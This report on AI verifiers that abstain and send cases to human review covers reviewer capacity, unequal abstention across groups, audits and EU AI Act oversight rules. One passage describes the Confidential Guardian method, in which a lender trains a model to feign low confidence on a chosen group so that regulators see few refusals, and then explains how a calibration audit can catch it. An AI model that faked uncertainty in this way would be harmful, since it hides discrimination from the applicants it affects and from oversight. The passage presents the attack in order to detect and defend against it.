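No clinician reviewed the deferred audits in this study. The reliability figures assume that reviewers would get 90% of them right, regardless of difficulty, so no system could score above 90%. The last column shows how much the results depend on this assumption. If reviewers got 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. Neither would qualify if reviewers got about 60% right, as Bondi and colleagues' participants did on deferred photographs.

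A target of 76% is also modest for a safety check. Based on the table, about 16% of Sonnet 5's verdicts given without review were wrong, and 22% of GPT-5.4's. The framework can also limit severe failures, for example by capping the probability of a particular event or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. A safety verifier would need such a limit, because harmless and disastrous errors count equally in the reliability figure.

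### Limits set by reviewers' time

The reviewers' capacity limits abstention whatever the costs are. If agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and nine reviewers can together finish 108 cases an hour, the verifier can abstain on at most 10.8% of actions. Keeping the reviewers no more than 80% busy, to avoid long queues, lowers the limit to 8.6%. If the agents then propose 2,000 actions an hour, the limit falls to 4.3%.

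*Flow-by-Flow* examines whether such limits can be kept as the workload grows. If the work sent to reviewers grows by 30% a year and their number is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the work by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. A one-off reduction in a verifier's abstention rate would likewise only postpone overload. To keep the workload constant while the number of actions doubles every year, the abstention rate would have to halve every year.

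The paper also cites evidence from patent examiners, who searched less and granted more patents after promotions reduced their hours per application. Those patents were less likely to be valid. An overloaded review team could therefore appear to keep up with a verifier's abstentions while approving more unsafe actions.

Its remedy is to cap the work admitted to review, using features a program can count, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application. For coding agents, these might be the number of files or servers an action affects. Once the cap is reached, further requests wait. The model behind the proposal is theoretical, and its parameters are assumed rather than measured. The model describes institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much people submit. A company that runs its own agents has an easier task, since it can slow them down when the queue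 fills.

### Who has to wait

An overall limit on abstention can hide large differences between groups of users. For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier decides 900 cases from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and gets 10% of the majority cases and 20% of the minority cases wrong. It then starts to abstain when its confidence is low.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
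| Error rate before abstaining | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| Error rate on decided cases | 1.4% | 25% | 3.2% |

The overall error rate falls by more than two thirds, but people in the minority wait for a review twice as often and get more wrong decisions when their cases aren't reviewed. This happens if the classifier makes its errors on the minority with high confidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention can widen such gaps even as average accuracy improves. It also found that abstention can work well for models that are equally accurate on all groups without it.

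In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider the legal consequences of abstention in the United Kingdom, using credit and the risk of reoffending as examples. Lenders often have less data on groups they served badly in the past, so a model will be less certain about applicants from those groups. A confidence threshold that is the same for everyone then sends more of these applicants to manual review, where they wait longer and the decision depends more on the individual loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010.

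They consider it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and attach a warning to uncertain ones. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. Officers might follow wrong predictions, as people did in the wildlife experiment.

An institution can also deliberately abuse abstention. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model artificially uncertain about these applicants and sends them through a long review that many will abandon, so regulators would see few refusals.

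To show that this is possible, they trained models to give the right answer with artificially low confidence in a chosen group. With *C* possible answers, the training pushes the probability of the correct one towards

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where ε sets how far it stays ahead of the others. On a credit dataset, they targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the model aims for 60% confidence on these applicants, although it was right about 94% of them. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing.

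An audit of calibration can detect the manipulation, because the manipulated model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the audit's result without revealing the model. On the credit data, the proof took less than half a second per case. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs, it took about five and a half minutes per image, so an audit with 1,000 images would take nearly four days.

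The audit works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the targeted group. Poor calibration can be accidental, so a failed audit doesn't prove intent and should be investigated. A model with well-calibrated confidence scores would pass even if it abstained mostly on people from one group, so operators should also record abstention rates, waiting times and final decisions for each group.

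### Fewer abstentions without more false accepts

A verifier that better ranks cases by their likelihood of error can decide more of them at the same risk. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes a way to improve this ranking without changing the model or training several separate ones. Training a neural network produces a series of intermediate versions, which developers can save and compare. Cases on which those versions disagree are more likely to be errors.

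A second verifier can settle some of the abstentions before they reach a person, as in the citation-checking cascade. The first verifier should then abstain more often because each abstention costs less, although people may still see fewer cases. If the second check costs 10 cents and settles half of its cases correctly, an abstention by the first verifier costs an average of $2.60 instead of $5. Under Chow's rule, the first verifier's limit then falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 19,000.

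A verifier can also approve part of an answer. In the earlier example of an answer with three claims, the whole answer passes 51% of the time, but an average of 2.4 claims pass. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) defines an operation that keeps the most valuable set of claims that can be certified together and logs the rest. In a test on questions with supporting documents, the framework's check for contradictions caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. The examples of partial answers use illustrative numbers, so they don't show how useful such answers are in practice.

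Dropping a claim can change the meaning of what remains. "Take this drug" is dangerous advice if the verifier has removed "unless you have kidney disease". Approving only some of an agent's actions has a similar problem when the actions depend on one another. If an agent plans to copy files and then delete the originals, approving only the deletion would lose the files. Partial approval is safest when the parts are independent, such as separate branches in a clean-up request. Unlike rewriting an answer until it passes, it doesn't give the verifier repeated chances to accept a faulty claim.

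### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 14*). The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context (activeMind.legal, *Article 14*).

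None of this applies as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to take effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

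The article sets no maximum abstention rate, no limit on reviewers' workload and no minimum share of errors they must catch. Its only number is in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. According to the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so in effect every match must go to human review. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

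Technical standards are supposed to turn the general requirements into procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was partly meant to give companies time to obtain these standards, and that work on the European standards was continuing. The European standards could still introduce numerical limits. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework asks organizations to define and document their oversight processes, but it doesn't set a maximum abstention rate either.

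For now, operators have to choose their own limits. Once Article 14 applies, an operator that sends 900 cases an hour to nine reviewers may find it hard to argue that people are overseeing the system effectively, even though the article does not mention abstention.
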